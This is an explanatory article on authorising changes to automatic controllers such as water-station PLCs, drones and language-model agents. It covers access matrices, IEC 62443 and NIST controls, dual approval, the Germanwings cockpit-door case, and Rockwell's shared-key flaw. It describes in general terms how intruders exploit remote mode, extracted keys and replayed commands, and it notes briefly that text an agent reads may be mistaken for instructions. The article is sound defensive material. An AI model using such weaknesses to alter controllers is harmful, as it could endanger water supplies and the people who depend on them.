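# Who may change an autonomous controller's instructions or mode, and how that authority is checked

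## What counts as changing a controller's instructions or mode?

A controller is a device or program that reads its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each action. Controllers range from household thermostats to systems that run water pumps, factory machines, trains and driverless cars, and some of the newest are software agents that work on text. People still have to instruct, correct and stop these systems, so every controller has some way for a person to change its behaviour. Unauthorised people may be able to use it too.

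Engineers often use the word "controller" more narrowly. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a controller in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as a device or program that automatically regulates a variable, such as a pressure or a water level. The wider sense also includes a drone following a route or an agent answering email, neither of which holds any single variable steady.

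### An automatic pumping station

A small station might pump drinking water from an underground chamber to a tank on a hill. A sensor measures the water level in the tank. The pump starts when the level falls to 2 metres and stops when it reaches 4 metres. A second sensor shuts the pump off if the water in the chamber runs low, because running dry can wreck the pump.

The device that makes these decisions is a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. It reads the sensors, works out what the pump should do, sends the command and repeats. NIST calls this a control loop and says each round takes from milliseconds to minutes. Nobody could approve each step at that pace, and most stations are unstaffed. Many of the roughly 152,000 public drinking water systems in the United States have few staff, according to Homeland Security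 Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*, and they use remote connections so that employees can check distant tanks and suppliers can diagnose faults without driving out. Attackers tried to use such connections against at least 30 systems in Minnesota in July 2026.

The PLC's instructions are whatever it follows in machine-readable form. They include the program (start the pump when the level is low), the settings the program uses (2 metres, 4 metres) and the firmware, which is the maker's software underneath the program. In other controllers, the instructions may be a route or a written prompt.

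A mode is a state that determines what the controller does and which commands it accepts. In automatic mode the program controls when the pump runs, and in manual mode a person does. Every station of this kind needs a manual mode for emergencies, maintenance and failures of the automatic system. At this one, manual mode bypasses the low-water cut-off in the chamber but leaves the low-water alarm working, so an operator fighting a fire can keep pumping past the usual limit and still be warned that the water is low.

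That operator is using an override, a human command that takes precedence over what the controller would otherwise do. Some overrides change the mode, while others only set a single output.

Before obeying a command to change its instructions or mode, the controller may run two separate checks. Authentication establishes who or what sent the command, and authorisation decides whether that sender may give it now. Suppose a contractor whose job is only to read levels logs in with a genuine account and tries to load a new program. Authentication succeeds, but authorisation should fail. Authorisation might also fail for the station's own engineer, who may normally load programs but not while the fire brigade is drawing water from the tank.

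### Eight things a person might do to it

The commands a person can send to the station vary considerably in how much they affect and how hard they are to undo.

| Action | How far it reaches | How it is undone |
|---|---|---|
| Read a level | Changes nothing at the station | Nothing to undo, though the reader keeps the knowledge |
| Change a setpoint (a target value, such as the 4-metre stop level) | One number; the rest of the program carries on | Enter the old value |
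| Force an output (hold the pump on or off whatever the program computes) | One piece of equipment | Remove the force, provided somebody knows it is there |
| Switch from automatic to manual | Every decision the program was making about the pump | Switch back, after checking that the levels are in range |
| Stop the station | All pumping, while the town draws down the tank | Restart, after clearing any fault |
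| Load a new program | Everything the PLC does from then on, including its alarms | Reload the old program, if a clean copy exists |
| Update the firmware | The layer beneath the program, on which every other function depends | Reinstall the earlier version where the maker allows it; otherwise repair or replace the PLC |
| Reset a password | No effect on the pump; decides who can send later commands | Easy for whoever holds the new password, hard for everyone else |

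Changing a setpoint, program or firmware changes the instructions. Switching to manual changes the mode, as does stopping the controller on most PLCs. Forcing an output changes neither, because the program keeps running and the PLC only overrides its value for that output. Resetting a password also changes neither, but it changes who can alter the instructions or mode next.

"Undone" in the table means that the controller is back as it was, though the water may not be. An operator can correct a wrong setpoint in seconds, but if the tank has overflowed all night, the correction comes too late, so a small, easily reversed command can still do serious harm. NIST gives the example of an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a setpoint. The sender is genuine and is allowed to change that number, so the command passes both authentication and authorisation. Only a limit on the permitted values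 would catch the mistake.

Nobody needs to update firmware within thirty seconds, though someone may well need to stop a pump that quickly. According to NIST, the supplier and the user of an industrial system both need to test a software update thoroughly before it is installed, and the owner has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead.

Just reading a controller's mode can help an intruder. MITRE's *Detect Operating Mode* (2020), an entry in the US non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, explains that an intruder who learns a PLC's current mode also learns whether it can be reprogrammed.

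### Why the mode can matter more than the program

Automatic and manual describe who runs the pump. A PLC also has modes that govern the PLC itself. Names and details vary by maker, but MITRE's *Change Operating Mode* (2020) lists three that are common:

- In program mode an engineer can load or alter the program, and the PLC often halts its logic and may switch its outputs off.
- In run mode the PLC executes its program and drives the equipment, and it accepts no new program.
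- In remote mode a person can change the PLC's mode from another computer.

Remote mode concerns permission more than behaviour, so makers combine it with run and program modes. Rockwell Automation, a large American maker of PLCs, lists five combinations in its manual page *Controller Operation Modes*. A key switch on the front of the controller selects run, program or remote, and the remote position covers three of the five.

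| Mode | Program drives the equipment | Edits over a live connection | Loading a whole new program | Mode change from software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Yes | No | No | No |
| Remote Run | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remote Test | No (the program executes, but does not control outputs) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remote Program | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first two rows, Run and Remote Run, the same program starts and stops the same pump at the same levels, so a town supplied by the station would notice no difference. But in Run the controller rejects every change in the last three columns. In Remote Run it accepts edits immediately, and although it rejects a whole new program, it accepts a command to enter Remote Program, where it will accept one. Switching from Run to Remote Run therefore makes most of the other changes possible.

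A mode change can matter more than a program change because it alters what the controller will accept next without changing the program files. An engineer who compares the files can see that a program was replaced, but not that the mode was changed. The Triton malware was built to attack one make of safety controller, and according to MITRE, the controller had to be in program mode before the attackers could insert their code.

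A mode change can also do harm directly. When a Rockwell controller enters Program mode, its outputs go to whatever state the engineers configured for that mode. Rockwell Automation warns that this can be dangerous and therefore tells users not to treat Program mode as an emergency stop. At the station, the pump might stop or keep running, depending on a choice that someone made at installation and may have forgotten. A controller can also change mode without a command. Rockwell Automation's *Controller modes of operation* describes a fault mode, which the controller enters by itself after a serious unhandled fault and cannot leave for Run until the fault is cleared.

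### Agents whose instructions are text

A language-model agent is also a controller. It is a program that uses a model like those behind chatbots to carry out tasks with other software. It reads messages, files and web pages and acts on them, for example by sending an email or changing a record, often without a person approving each step. Its instructions are text, some from the user and some from the company that deploys it, whose standing orders are called the system prompt. The material the agent works on is also text, so it could be mistaken for instructions, unlike the water level that a PLC receives as a number.

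### Two ways to get it wrong

A controller that checks commands can make two kinds of error. It can reject a legitimate command or accept it too late, which is a false refusal, or it can obey an illegitimate command, which is a false acceptance. Late acceptance counts as an error because the equipment keeps running during the check. If a tank will overflow in three minutes, a stop command that takes four minutes to check has failed.

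The link between the errors is easy to see when a check produces a score. A phone that recognises its owner's face computes how well a face matches and unlocks above some threshold. Raising the threshold lets fewer strangers in but turns the owner away more often in bad light. NIST, in an explanation of biometric matching, suggests that a good setting for a phone might let a stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and shut the owner out once in 100,000. That setting gives priority to letting the owner in, whereas keeping strangers out would presumably matter more for a bank vault.

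Passwords and keys give no score, but adding more of them has a similar effect. Suppose that each check wrongly stops a legitimate operator with probability *r* and wrongly passes an intruder with probability *a*, and that the checks fail independently. If a command must pass *n* checks in a row, then

false refusal = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ  and  false acceptance = *a*ⁿ.

If, for illustration, *r* is 1% and *a* is 10%, one check refuses 1% of good commands and passes 10% of bad ones, while three checks refuse about 3% and pass 0.1%. If staff send 2,000 good commands a year, the number refused rises from about 20 with one check to about 60 with three, and some of those refusals will come at night during an alarm.

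Adding a spare route, so that passing either of two checks is enough, has the opposite effect. The legitimate operator is locked out only when both checks fail, which happens once in 10,000 times, but an intruder can try both and gets through 19% of the time.

Assuming independence makes both results look better than they are. A thief with an operator's laptop may find every password saved on it, and one network failure may disable both routes. The trade-off is also only a tendency. A better kind of check, such as a credential that is harder to copy but no harder to use, can reduce both errors, though making an existing check stricter usually does not. NIST says that access to industrial systems should be strictly controlled but should not hamper people's interaction with the machine, and it calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

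### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, called this problem the "always/never" dilemma in the context of nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks. Arceneaux, another scholar of nuclear command, describes it as the requirement that weapons always launch when ordered but never without proper authorisation. The equivalent requirement for a controller is to obey every authorised command (no false refusals) and no others (no false acceptances).

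In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feaver (2017) said that measures to ensure nuclear weapons can be used when ordered can weaken protections against unauthorized use, and vice versa. Letting junior commanders use the weapons without waiting for the president would make it harder for an enemy to disable the arsenal by striking first, but it would also raise the risk that someone confused in the middle of a battle would use one without authority. Locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters a code guard against theft and misuse, but they add one more thing that has to work when the weapon is needed. Feaver thought that the best balance changes with technology and the threat.

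Feaver also described a "paradox of control". The more tightly senior levels restrict their subordinates, even to the point of preventing them from doing their jobs, the more incentive the subordinates have to find work-arounds that their superiors may not know about. Similarly, pumping station staff who are refused 60 times a year may well share one password or leave the controller in remote mode. If they do, the stricter check will have raised false refusals without lowering false acceptances.

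A nuclear weapon that refuses an order stays in its silo, which is at least physically safe, but a pumping station that refuses a command carries on with whatever it was already doing. The station also takes many kinds of command, so its designers, unlike nuclear planners, can be lenient about reading a level and very strict about firmware, where a day's delay does little harm. They have the least freedom with password resets, because if the station wrongly accepts one from an intruder, it may then wrongly refuse every command from the legitimate staff.

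## Who should be allowed to make which change?

Before a controller can decide whether a sender may give a command, somebody has to write down who may do what. Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have usually done this with a table with people and programs on one side and the things they might use on the other.

### The access matrix

In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) called this table an access matrix. It has a row for each user, program or other party with its own powers and a column for each thing that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists what that party may do to that thing, and an empty cell means no access.

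Lampson wanted to control programs as well as protect data. He first described a simpler system in which programs could only send each other messages, and each program handled its messages as it liked. No program could damage another, but nobody could stop a runaway program. The matrix solves this by including running programs among the objects it lists, so somebody else can hold permission to stop one.

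People also need to change the matrix, and Lampson gave rules for that. One party may change another's permissions for an object in three ways:

- It may remove permissions if it has "control" over the other party.
- It may pass on a permission of its own if that permission carries a mark, the copy flag, that allows this.
- It may add any permission if it is an "owner" of the object.

A water utility that owns a PLC can let a contractor load programs onto it. The contractor can pass that permission to a subcontractor only if the utility sets the copy flag.

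These rules do not let an owner take access away from others. Lampson left open whether owners should have that power, but noted that most systems gave it to them. For those systems, he suggested a "protected" mark that would defend one owner's access against another owner. The mark would mainly help people repair faulty programs, because it would stop a program from cutting off the person trying to fix it. A utility has the same interest in keeping its access to a PLC, even if an intruder is using a contractor's account.

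A single cell can therefore be misleading. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever reach a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access to it, can change who has access, can change who may make that change, and so on.

### How to fill in the cells

Saltzer and Schroeder's best-known advice is to give every user and program only the permissions the job requires, which they call the principle of least privilege. This limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen account and leaves fewer users and programs to investigate when something goes wrong.

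Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended denying access by default. Legitimate users will soon complain if a designer forgets to grant them a permission, but nobody may notice a missing prohibition until an intruder exploits it. Saltzer and Schroeder called wrongly refusing access a safe failure, and for stored files it usually is. It is less safe for a pump, because the person refused may be an operator trying to stop an overflow. A utility that denies access by default should therefore test its emergency commands before it needs them.

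Filling in a cell for every person soon becomes impractical. A utility with 40 staff, 200 PLCs and 8 possible actions would face 64,000 decisions. Most organisations instead give permissions to roles, such as "operator", and assign people to those roles. David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of NIST set out this approach in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). With five roles and the same rules for every PLC, the utility has 40 decisions about what each role may do and 40 about which role each person gets. MITRE's *Authorization Enforcement* (2020) recommends roles for industrial devices for this reason and points to ready-made sets of roles for electric power equipment.

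Least privilege does not stop people from misusing permissions that their jobs require. Accountants have long dealt with that problem by dividing a task among several people, a practice called separation of duty. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought it into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their example, different people authorise a purchase order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise payment. A buyer who authorises a fake order then needs a colleague to record a fake delivery.

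Clark and Wilson's most basic rule was that whoever creates or certifies a procedure for changing data may not also run it on real data. For a PLC, this means the person who writes a program should not load it. A small utility may be unable to permanently assign those jobs to different people, but it can separate them for each program. Two engineers can both write and load programs, provided neither loads their own.

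### A matrix for the pumping station

The table below applies these ideas to the pumping station. Actions are in rows and roles are in columns, the reverse of Lampson's layout, because the actions have longer names. This is one reasonable version, and a utility with different staff would fill it in differently.

| Action | Operator | Shift supervisor | Maintenance engineer | Outside contractor | Manufacturer |
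|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a level | Yes | Yes | Yes | During a booked job | During a booked job |
| Change a setpoint | Within narrow limits | Within wide limits | Within wide limits | No | No |
| Force an output | No | Approves | Carries out | No | No |
| Switch from automatic to manual | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stop the station | Yes | Yes | Yes | When on site | No |
| Load a new program | No | Approves | Checks and loads | Writes | No |
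| Update the firmware | No | Approves | Installs | No | Supplies |
| Reset a password | No | Approves | Carries out, never for own account | No | No |

Operators have few permissions, but they can take urgent actions, switching to manual or stopping the station, without asking anyone. The limits on setpoints catch typing errors no matter who makes them.

The contractor who writes a program cannot load it, and the manufacturer that supplies firmware cannot install it. Many real suppliers do have remote access that lets them make such changes directly. This is convenient when an engineer is hours away, but the utility then depends on the supplier's honesty and on the supplier's own security.

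The shift supervisor approves the most powerful changes but carries out none of them, so someone who steals only a supervisor's password or only an engineer's cannot replace the program. That protection would disappear if the utility gave one person both roles to cover a holiday.

Some rules do not fit in a cell. For instance, to stop the engineer from loading a program during a fire, the controller must check for a fire as well as the engineer's role. Withdrawing a permission can also cause problems. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that when an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, letting the person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off immediately may be very disruptive. If the utility stops an engineer halfway through loading a program, the PLC may have no working program.

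The table also lacks a row for editing the table itself, which is the most powerful action because whoever can do it can give themselves every other permission. For these edits, the utility might require approval from both the supervisor and a manager outside the shift, neither of whom works on the PLC.

### What the standards offer

IEC 62443 is the main international standard for industrial security. Its part 3-3 covers whole control systems, and requirement SR 2.1 deals with authorisation. The first edition, from August 2013, is still in use. European standards bodies adopted it unchanged as IEC (2019), and MITRE still cited it in a page revised in May 2026. Part 4-2 has matching requirements for individual products. The one on authorisation may change soon, because a European draft amendment, IEC (2026), would modify it.

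The standard has four security levels, which rise with the skill and resources of the attacker the system should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 covers attacks by well-funded specialists. SR 2.1 requires more capabilities at higher levels.

| What the control system must be able to do | First required at |
|---|---|
| Enforce permissions for human users | Level 1 |
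| Enforce them for programs and devices as well, on every interface | Level 2 |
| Let an authorised person or role change which permissions each role has | Level 2 |
| Let a supervisor manually override a user's permissions for a set time or sequence of events | Level 3 |
| Require dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process | Level 4 |

Supervisor override is for unusual conditions in which an operator needs more privileges than the role normally gives. CIP, an open-source project that maintains Linux for industrial equipment, describes it as temporarily raising a normal user's privileges in a way that staff can control and the system records. For example, a supervisor could let the operator force an output for half an hour on a night when the engineer cannot be reached.

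It seems odd to require supervisor override only from level 3. Fires and burst pipes happen regardless of an attacker's skill, and a small utility is at least as likely as a large one to have the wrong person on duty. Yet *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends level 2 as the minimum for industrial components, and a product can reach that level with neither supervisor override nor dual approval. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for a widely used program for supervising industrial plants, lists both as "Fail". The only other failure it lists is for limits on simultaneous sessions, which the standard also requires only from level 3. Where the software has no override, staff may share the supervisor's password instead, which leaves no reliable record of who did what.

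A high level also does not show that a plant uses these features. Part 3-3 covers only what a system is capable of, not the level an installation achieves, so a utility could buy a level 4 system and never switch on dual approval.

US federal agencies use a different catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The current version is the fifth revision, published in 2020 and updated in small ways since. Several of its controls bear on the pumping station:

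- AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve the commands that an organisation selects.
- AC-3(10) provides for an audited override of access controls, under conditions and by roles that the organisation defines in advance. NIST's examples of such conditions include a threat to human life.
- CM-5 requires organisations to define and enforce who may make changes to a system, and CM-5(4) adds dual authorisation for selected changes.

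The NIST catalogue leaves each organisation to decide which commands need two approvals, including whether a setpoint change does. A utility that adopts these controls therefore still has to draw up its own authorisation matrix.

### When two people must agree

Under dual approval, a command takes effect only when two authorised people consent. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this to a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys. Once different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. They credited Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, with pointing out that the idea was relevant to computers.

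With the illustrative rates used earlier, requiring a second independent approval cuts false acceptances from 10% to 1% and raises false refusals from 1% to about 2%. The extra refusals matter little for a firmware update that the utility has planned for weeks.

The larger drawback of requiring a second approver is delay. Suppose each possible approver has a 70% chance of answering the phone within ten minutes at night. With one possible approver, 30% of urgent commands at night will wait longer than that. If approvers' absences are unrelated, the share falls to 9% with two and about 3% with three. But each additional approver is another person an attacker could deceive, and a dishonest engineer could choose the one who asks the fewest questions.

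The guidance in IEC 62443 advises against dual approval where someone must act immediately to protect health, safety or the environment, as in an emergency shutdown. An earlier NIST text, preserved in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, similarly stated that organisations do not require dual authorisation when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The current text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, instead says that organisations should consider the risk in such cases. This wording allows an organisation to require dual authorisation for urgent commands that would be dangerous if misused, but it gives weaker support for exempting a stop command.

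The benefit shrinks if the approvals are not independent. Suppose that in a share *c* of attacks, whoever obtains the first approval automatically obtains the second. If each approval alone would pass a bad command with probability *a*, then

false acceptance = *a* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*).

When *a* is 10%, the false acceptance rate is 1% if *c* is 0, 2.8% if *c* is 0.2, and 10% if *c* is 1. In the last case, the second approval adds delay but no protection.

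If the engineer and the supervisor both approve a change by entering their passwords on the same control room computer, malicious software on it can capture both passwords. It could also display a harmless change while sending a different one to the programmable logic controller (PLC), so both people would approve a change they had not seen. The supervisor should approve from a separate device that shows what the PLC is about to receive.

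Rank can have the same effect. If a supervisor proposes a change and then tells a junior operator to approve it, the log will contain two names for one person's decision. The second approver needs enough knowledge to judge the change and enough independence to refuse it. Someone from another team may be a better choice than a subordinate, even if they take longer to reach.

Two approvers can also conspire. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair do not always work together, and Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random for a similar reason. A utility with three engineers can do little of either, so its best remaining defence may be a record that neither approver can edit.

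### When authorised people want different things

Even a perfect permission matrix can allow two commands that conflict. For example, an engineer who is allowed to switch a pump off does so to clean it, and then a control room operator who is allowed to switch it on does so because the tank is low.

NASA engineers worked on this problem with a system at Johnson Space Center that turned wastewater into drinking water. *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004) describes the system, which had four subsystems and more than 200 sensors and actuators. It ran unattended around the clock from January 2001 to April 2002, but people still had to replace filter membranes, calibrate sensors and clear tubes.

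When a person cleared the tubes of the biological processor by hand, the pressure could leave its normal range, and the control software would then shut the processor down. The team therefore had users request permission for each job. If the request succeeded, the software put the valves and pumps in the right state and suspended any automatic responses that would interfere.

The system gave each part of the machine to one holder at a time. It granted a request only if nobody else held

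- the part in question,
- anything inside that part, or
- anything that contained it.

One person could therefore work on the biological processor while another worked on the reverse-osmosis filter. If a job affected several subsystems, the person doing it got control of the whole machine and everyone else had to wait. This rule was stricter than necessary, as Martin and colleagues acknowledged, because the software's models were not detailed enough to predict which jobs would conflict.

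The rule gives permission to whoever asks first, regardless of how important the task is, so a routine calibration can block an urgent repair. Martin and colleagues saw that enforcing a refusal could prevent someone from acting in an emergency, which they found especially troubling in a life-support system. They were still building an override. In the meantime, the software showed a refused user what the conflicts were and who held the conflicting permission. The user could ask that person to release it or go ahead by hand. Regardless of permissions, anyone could switch off a pump at the machine.

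That arrangement relied on the users being trained astronauts who wanted to cooperate. The software did not check their credentials for each job, because its purpose was to coordinate them. It would have done little to stop a user who meant harm.

### The cockpit door of Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the captain left the co-pilot alone in the cockpit during the cruise, and the co-pilot deliberately set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. During the descent of about ten minutes, the crew outside used the keypad and the interphone and knocked on the cockpit door, but he did not open it.

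Airlines had fitted reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On this type of door, a crew member outside could enter an emergency code on a keypad. A buzzer then sounded in the cockpit, and if nobody there responded for about 15 seconds, the door unlocked briefly. A pilot inside could refuse entry by moving a switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad for five minutes.

The cockpit door lock handles two dangers well. If the pilot inside has collapsed, nobody touches the switch and the code opens the door. If a hijacker has forced the code out of a flight attendant, the pilot can keep the door shut. But if the pilot inside is the danger, the door should open, and the lock cannot distinguish this case from the hijacking because both produce a valid code from outside and a refusal from inside.

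Any fixed rule for that conflict is therefore a bet on which side the danger is on. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is inside when the two sides disagree. Letting the inside win fails with probability *p*, and letting the outside win fails with probability 1 − *p*. If both failures are equally disastrous, the first rule is better when *p* is below one half. After 2001 it probably seemed obvious that *p* was that low, and it may still be true. The BEA's recommendations concerned pilots' medical checks, support for pilots and the limits of medical confidentiality, and left the lock unchanged.

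Instead, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended within days of the crash that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, as many US airlines already did. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would come in and could open the door from inside. Pilots' associations objected that this gave more people access to the cockpit and kept the door open for longer. In 2016 the agency relaxed its advice and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments, and in 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule.

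### Who should win?

Designers have several simple orders of priority to choose from, and each of them fails somewhere.

| Who wins | A case where it works | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person over the automation | A broken sensor tells the pump to run dry | A tired operator turns off a protection that was working |
| The person on site | The engineer has a hand in the pump | The person on site is the danger, as on flight 9525 |
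| The more senior person | Two engineers disagree about a setting | The senior person cannot see the equipment |
| Whoever asked first | Two jobs would interfere with each other | A routine job blocks an urgent one |
| Whoever spoke last | An operator corrects a mistake | Two people keep undoing each other's commands |
| Whoever wants to stop | A machine is about to injure someone | Firefighters need the water |

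Stopping is the most defensible default for equipment that is safe at rest. EU machinery law follows this principle by letting the selected mode override every other mode except the emergency stop. An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state, and stopping a pumping station is unsafe whenever supplying the town with water matters more than protecting the pump.

No single order of priority is safe for every action, but a utility can choose one for each action and limit how long whoever has priority keeps control. At the pumping station, the engineer cleaning the pump could keep it off with a padlock on its power switch, which nobody in the control room can override. For a setpoint, the control room could take over after a short warning, with a record of who did so and an automatic return to normal after an hour. If the engineer falls ill while holding the padlock's key, the town may run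 short of water, so somebody else needs a way to remove the padlock after checking that nobody is inside the pump.

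## How does a controller check that a command is authorised?

A permission matrix lists who may do what, but a controller can establish who gave a command only from the position of a switch or a message received by wire or radio. The available checks range from a metal key to cryptographic signatures from several people, and they differ in what they prove about the sender.

### A key on the front panel

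The simplest check is whether someone is standing at the machine. On many Rockwell Automation PLCs, a key switch selects RUN, PROG (program) or REM (remote). In RUN, according to Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode*, the controller prohibits program edits, new programs and firmware updates. This applies to everyone, including an intruder with a stolen password. In PROG, the controller accepts changes but does not run the equipment, and only someone at the panel can start it again.

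Turning the switch proves that someone with the key was at the panel, but not who it was. If the key stays in the switch, any visitor to the building can turn it. Rockwell Automation therefore recommends removing the key, and MITRE's *Operating Mode Restriction* adds that owners need a procedure for managing the keys.

The remote position gives up most of this protection because it lets software change the mode. The switch is then evidence only that someone once left it in remote. An intruder who can connect with the engineering software needs only the menu described in Rockwell Automation's *Use the Logix Designer Application to Change the Operation Mode* to make the controller accept a new program.

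Official advice differs on whether the switch may be left in remote. MITRE regards either run or remote as appropriate during normal operation. Seven US agencies, including the FBI, give stricter advice in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which they issued after intruders altered PLC programs. They advise owners to keep the switch in run, move it only to update the controller and move it back immediately afterwards. The stricter advice is safer for any controller that outsiders might reach over a network.

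Requiring someone to turn a key at the controller also takes more staff time. Suppose a utility has 40 stations, each a two-hour round trip away, and changes each program twice a year. Its engineers would spend 160 hours a year driving, which helps explain why some switches are left in remote. Some controllers have no physical switch. For those, the agencies recommend software settings that limit who can change the program remotely, but these settings do not prove that anyone is present.

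In July 2026 the agencies added a warning that switching to run also locks in whatever program is already loaded. If an intruder has replaced the program, turning the key keeps the intruder's version in place and stops the utility's engineers from repairing it remotely. The FBI and its partners therefore advise owners to compare the program with a known good copy before turning the key. Owners who restore a backup should check that too, because it may date from after the intrusion.

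The switch protects the program more than the values the program uses, such as setpoints. Operators need to change setpoints while the pump is running, so a controller in run mode usually still accepts new ones from the control room. It usually also accepts them from an intruder who can imitate the control room.

### Passwords and lists of permitted senders

A password lets an engineer work remotely, but it proves only that the sender knows the password, which someone else may have guessed, stolen or read in the manual. The same advisory tells owners to replace default passwords with complex, unique ones.

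Limiting the number of guesses makes a code harder to find. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, and at one guess a second an intruder could try them all in less than three hours. If the controller refuses all logins for an hour after five wrong guesses, trying them all takes about 83 days. But then anyone who deliberately enters five wrong codes can lock the operator out for an hour.

A gateway, a separate device that all outside connections must pass through, can limit password guesses from outside without affecting the operators in the control room. It can also require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, even if the PLC behind it is too simple to do so.

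A network allowlist names the devices from which a controller or firewall will accept messages. It keeps out strangers on the internet, even those with a valid password. However, it identifies a computer and not the person using it, so an intruder who takes over a listed workstation passes the check. It can also refuse authorised users, for example when an engineer's laptop breaks at night and nobody on duty can add the replacement to the list.

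### One secret for every workstation

Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers, a large family of PLCs, also checked that they were communicating with Rockwell's own engineering software, which proved its identity with a secret cryptographic key. Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021), named after the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, acknowledges that an attacker might discover this key and use it to connect to a controller from other software.

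Claroty's *Critical Authentication Bypass in Rockwell Software* explains that anyone who extracted the key could pose as an engineering workstation to any Logix controller, then change its program or install new firmware. The same key authenticated every customer's workstations, and the software containing it was on computers that Rockwell did not control. Claroty, a security company, was one of three groups that found the flaw independently, which suggests that the key was not especially well hidden.

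Even while the key was secret, this check identified only the make of software that was connecting, not the person using it. Rockwell Automation also sells a product that assigns permissions to roles, much like the matrix for the pumping station. An attacker with the key might bypass those permissions too, so an intruder could have loaded a program even if the utility had filled in every cell correctly.

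Claroty reported the flaw to Rockwell in 2019, and it became public in February 2021. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave it the maximum severity score of 10 in *Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers (Update A)* (2021) but knew of no public exploit at the time. In March 2026 Rockwell marked the flaw as exploited. The company has determined that no patch can fix it, presumably because attackers could extract a new built-in key in the same way.

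Rockwell's first remedy is to turn the switch to run. Its other main remedy is CIP Security, a protected version of the controllers' protocol in which each customer manages its own keys or certificates, so a key stolen from one utility no longer exposes the others. Many of the affected models do not support CIP Security, and for most of those Rockwell lists only the switch as a specific remedy. Rockwell Automation (2026) repeated both remedies in a notice to all its customers and told them to make sure no controller was exposed to the public internet.

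### Proving that a message is genuine and new

A message authentication code protects each command against alteration along the route, which a password checked at the start of a connection does not do. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender puts the key and the message through a function, usually based on a hash, which turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length. The sender attaches the result to the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the two results.

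If someone changes "stop at 4 metres" to "stop at 9 metres", the two results no longer match, and nobody without the key can work out the correct result for the altered message. A match proves that someone with the key produced exactly this message. Many radio links lack this check, including one that can apply the brakes of US freight trains.

A matching code does not prove when the message was sent. An eavesdropper could record a genuine "start the pump" command and its code at noon, then send both again at midnight. This is called a replay, and the code still matches because the message is unchanged. To prevent it, the sender has to include something that never repeats, such as a counter or the time, and the receiver has to keep a record of what it has already accepted.

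### How a drone checks a command

MAVLink is a common format for messages between drones and the ground stations that control them. Version 2 can add 13 bytes to each message. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* divides them into three fields:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Link identifier | 8 bits | The channel that carries the message, such as Wi-Fi or a telemetry radio |
| Timestamp | 48 bits | The time since the start of 2015, in steps of 10 microseconds |
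| Signature | 48 bits | The first 48 bits of a hash of the secret key and the message |

MAVLink calls the last field a signature, although it is really a message authentication code, because the same key both creates and checks it. The sender calculates

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + content + checksum + link identifier + timestamp),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and the plus signs mean that the parts are joined end to end. The full hash has 256 bits. Cutting it to 48 keeps messages short, which matters on a slow radio link, but makes a lucky guess more likely.

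It is still very unlikely. An attacker without the key who picks 48 bits at random has a chance of

2⁻⁴⁸ = 1 in 281,474,976,710,656,

or about 1 in 281 trillion. Somebody who sent 100 forged messages a second for a year would have about a 1 in 89,000 chance that the drone accepted even one.

That calculation assumes the attacker cannot guess the key. MAVLink lets owners generate the key from a phrase they type in. If the phrase is common, an attacker who has recorded one signed message can test millions of likely phrases on a computer without sending anything to the drone. A randomly generated key does not have this weakness.

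The timestamp prevents replay attacks. Suppose a ground station sends "land" with the timestamp 5,000,000 and, two seconds later, "continue" with the timestamp 5,200,000. An attacker records the first message and resends it after the second. The drone has already accepted 5,200,000 from that sender on that link, so it discards the older message. If the attacker raises the timestamp to 12,000,000, the signature no longer matches, because the ground station included the original timestamp in the hash. Changing the link identifier fails for the same reason.

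The drone keeps a separate record for each sender and link. Otherwise, a message sent over a slow radio might arrive after a newer one sent over Wi-Fi, and the drone would wrongly reject it. The drone also discards any message more than a minute behind its own clock, which protects it when it has no earlier message to compare with the new one.

These rules can still let repeated or delayed commands through. Under the specification, the drone rejects a timestamp smaller than the last one. It should also reject an equal timestamp, because otherwise an attacker could repeat the latest command. An attacker can also hold up a genuine message for less than a minute, and the drone can still accept it if nothing newer has arrived.

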